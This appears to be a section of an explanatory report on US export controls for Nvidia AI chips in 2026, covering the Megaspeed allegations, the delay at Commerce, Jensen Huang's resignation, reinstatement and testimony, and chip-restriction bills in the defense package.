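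The announcement still includes a promise to promote American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". Republican John Moolenaar was more categorical, saying in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is true of Blackwell sales to China but overstates the rule, under which BIS can still license a data center with large Chinese customers.

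### Megaspeed and the delay at Commerce

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud provider that advertises its partnership with Nvidia, faced accusations in 2025 of illegally shipping advanced chips to China. The New York Times reported that year that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and in November 2026 that it took its obligations under American export law extremely seriously.

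Megaspeed may have moved chips to China without a license, which would be smuggling, or rented chips in a Southeast Asian data center to Chinese companies, or both. The November rule restricts such rentals, and their legality before then is disputed. Much of the public argument conflates smuggling with renting.

On November 13, 2026, Bessent told CNBC that Treasury, State, Defense and the trade representative's office had for months favored putting Megaspeed on an export control list. He said Commerce "has the pen" and that reporters would have to ask it about its "internal processes". Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, called his remarks an unusually public rebuke. They also cite a New York Times report that Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. The Commerce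 Department did not immediately respond to Catalini and Rugaber.

Bessent's statement is stronger than most evidence about agency disagreements, because he is a cabinet member and named the departments on television. It also fits the general pattern in which Commerce controls the procedure and the other departments can only press their views. But Bessent had his own reasons to speak. He was assigning blame the day after Huang's resignation, when any official connected with chip exports would have wanted to be on record as favoring strict controls. A week later he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further limits.

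Lutnick's closeness to Huang is one of at least three possible reasons for the delay. Before BIS adds a company to the Entity List, it needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to think the company is a risk, and Commerce may have thought it didn't have them. Commerce may also have been protecting the trade truce, which was reportedly why BIS had held back other actions involving China. Bessent's account doesn't establish which of these reasons applied. AFP's *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (2026) reported his complaint that coverage of Huang's personal life was distracting attention from Nvidia's business dealings. Determining the reason for the delay would require evidence about those dealings.

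Commerce could act quickly when it chose to. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department restricted an American company in that case without waiting for other agencies, whereas several agencies were waiting for Commerce in the Megaspeed case.

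### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after news of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence suspects of spying for China, according to The New York Times. Nobody has proved that suspicion in public. The relationship matters to the export inquiry because Nvidia supplied Megaspeed and was responsible for checking whether its customers diverted chips. Even if Alice Huang was not a spy, an executive with an undisclosed tie to a customer is badly placed to judge warnings about that customer.

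The resignation did not end the inquiries. That day, MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reported that Democrats, who had won control of both chambers starting in January, were already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's licensing of them.

On November 23 Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Trump had publicly called for his reinstatement and afterward said the board had done "what we wanted them to do". According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Huang told senators that Trump had phoned him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials give the board assurances about his return.

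The board said Huang's return posed "no national security risk". Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what the board based this on and whether the FBI had briefed Huang. John Curtis of Utah wanted to know who in the government had given an opinion and what they had told the board. *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings* (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026) noted that senior Republicans mostly stayed quiet and that several of the loudest Republican critics were about to leave Congress.

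Trump's intervention complicates the case for a security motive, because he helped restore Huang as head of Nvidia while his own government was still investigating the company. He may have believed that Nvidia was too important to the AI race to be without Huang, and so acted to protect national strength as well as to do a favor. But whatever Huang's access was worth to him personally, it did not stop the same administration from restricting Nvidia's customers around the world with a rule issued a week before his reinstatement.

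### What Huang told Congress

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. They were from the Foreign Affairs Committee and the select committee on China, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Huang planned to apologize for having "brought turmoil to the company", according to PBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang appears for questioning on Capitol Hill* (2026). Lawmakers also asked him about Trump, Lutnick and the ballroom donation, and he often said that he did not recall.

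At the Senate Banking Committee's public hearing two days later, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked Huang about smuggling. Huang replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He had previously been sure that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

Huang's written statement is more careful. He wrote that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them or would do so. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was sending chips to China. Both statements are about what Huang and Nvidia believed, so they could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted every chip it bought.

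The legal question also extends beyond what Nvidia believed. Under the export regulations, a seller "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a decision to look away. Investigators therefore need to find out what warnings reached Nvidia and what it did about them. Scott told the hearing that he would demand that the company preserve all related documents, "no matter how tangential", according to the transcript Hendrix published.

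Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information, did not believe she was an intelligence asset, and never received a government briefing about her. The last point could embarrass the government more than him, because if US officials suspected an executive at a major buyer of restricted chips, they had a reason to warn the supplier.

Huang also said Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and a board committee on national security and export controls. Its chief security officer would report directly to him. He argued that no company could stop smuggling alone. That is probably right, but Nvidia sees who orders its chips long before the government does.

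Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee also authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. His testimony could clear up why Commerce waited on Megaspeed, which Huang can't explain.

### The bills in the defense package

Congress can also change the law, and in December 2026 it was close to doing so. In July, Senator Jim Banks had put his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers moved to add two more measures at about the same time, and Beijing denounced the plans as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support for the bills therefore predated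 the scandal, which then made them harder to oppose. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was a growing consensus for limits on chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

The table follows Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, an account that draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

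| Bill | What it would do | Who stands to lose business |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote use abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips | Nvidia, AMD and data centers with Chinese customers |
| Chip Security Act | Direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Sellers whose chips end up with smugglers |
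| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls | ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

Scott approved the measures on December 3, shortly before the hearing with Huang. This was his first public support for them and the last sign-off the bills needed, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill. As of December 4, Congress had not released the bill's final text, so the provisions could still change.

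The GAIN AI Act had failed at this stage a year earlier. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it, though $5 million was roughly Nvidia's lobbying budget for all subjects in 2025. The new bills are easier to defend as security measures because the ban on Blackwell sales applies even to chips that American customers don't need.

#### What the bills would change

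The Blackwell ban would cost Nvidia little at first, because the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China and the administration already refuses those sales. It would mainly stop the president from offering Blackwell in trade talks, or in exchange for a share of the revenue, until at least mid-2028. That would remove the most obvious alternative explanation for the refusal, which is that officials were saving the chip to trade.

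The 30-day window gives Congress only a weak check on licenses. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president can veto. To block an H200 license over Trump's objection, opponents would need two-thirds of both chambers within a month. Learning about licenses before the chips ship would probably help opponents more than the power to block the shipments. In 2026, the public learned that 879,868 chips had been approved, six months after the cutoff date of the records.

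Location tracking rests on simple physics. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip that someone had moved there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26

A reply within five milliseconds shows that the chip is within about 500 kilometers of the server that contacted it. A slow reply proves less, since distance is only one of the things that can cause a delay, and a chip that never replies may be in China or switched off. Tracking also doesn't show who is renting the chip. The Chip Security Act would therefore help against smuggling like that in the Texas case but would do little about remote use.

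Nvidia moved in the same direction on November 30, the day before the House interview, when it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Nvidia had a commercial reason to act first, because a seller that designs the tracking system has more say over what the system costs and what it reports.

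The MATCH Act comes closest to addressing Huawei's bottleneck, its manufacturers' lack of good equipment. The sales at stake are large, since ASML expects to make about 20% of its 2026 revenue in China, but they belong mostly to foreign companies. American toolmakers already face US controls and would benefit if their Dutch and Japanese rivals did too. An earlier version of the bill would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to allow servicing with US permission.

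None of this is direct evidence about the administration, which didn't write the bills. Congress also gives up no revenue of its own by restricting sales, and after the scandal its members had good reason to look tough on Nvidia. Marketplace suggested that Trump might have to bargain. To block the chip provisions, he would have to veto the whole defense bill. He vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.
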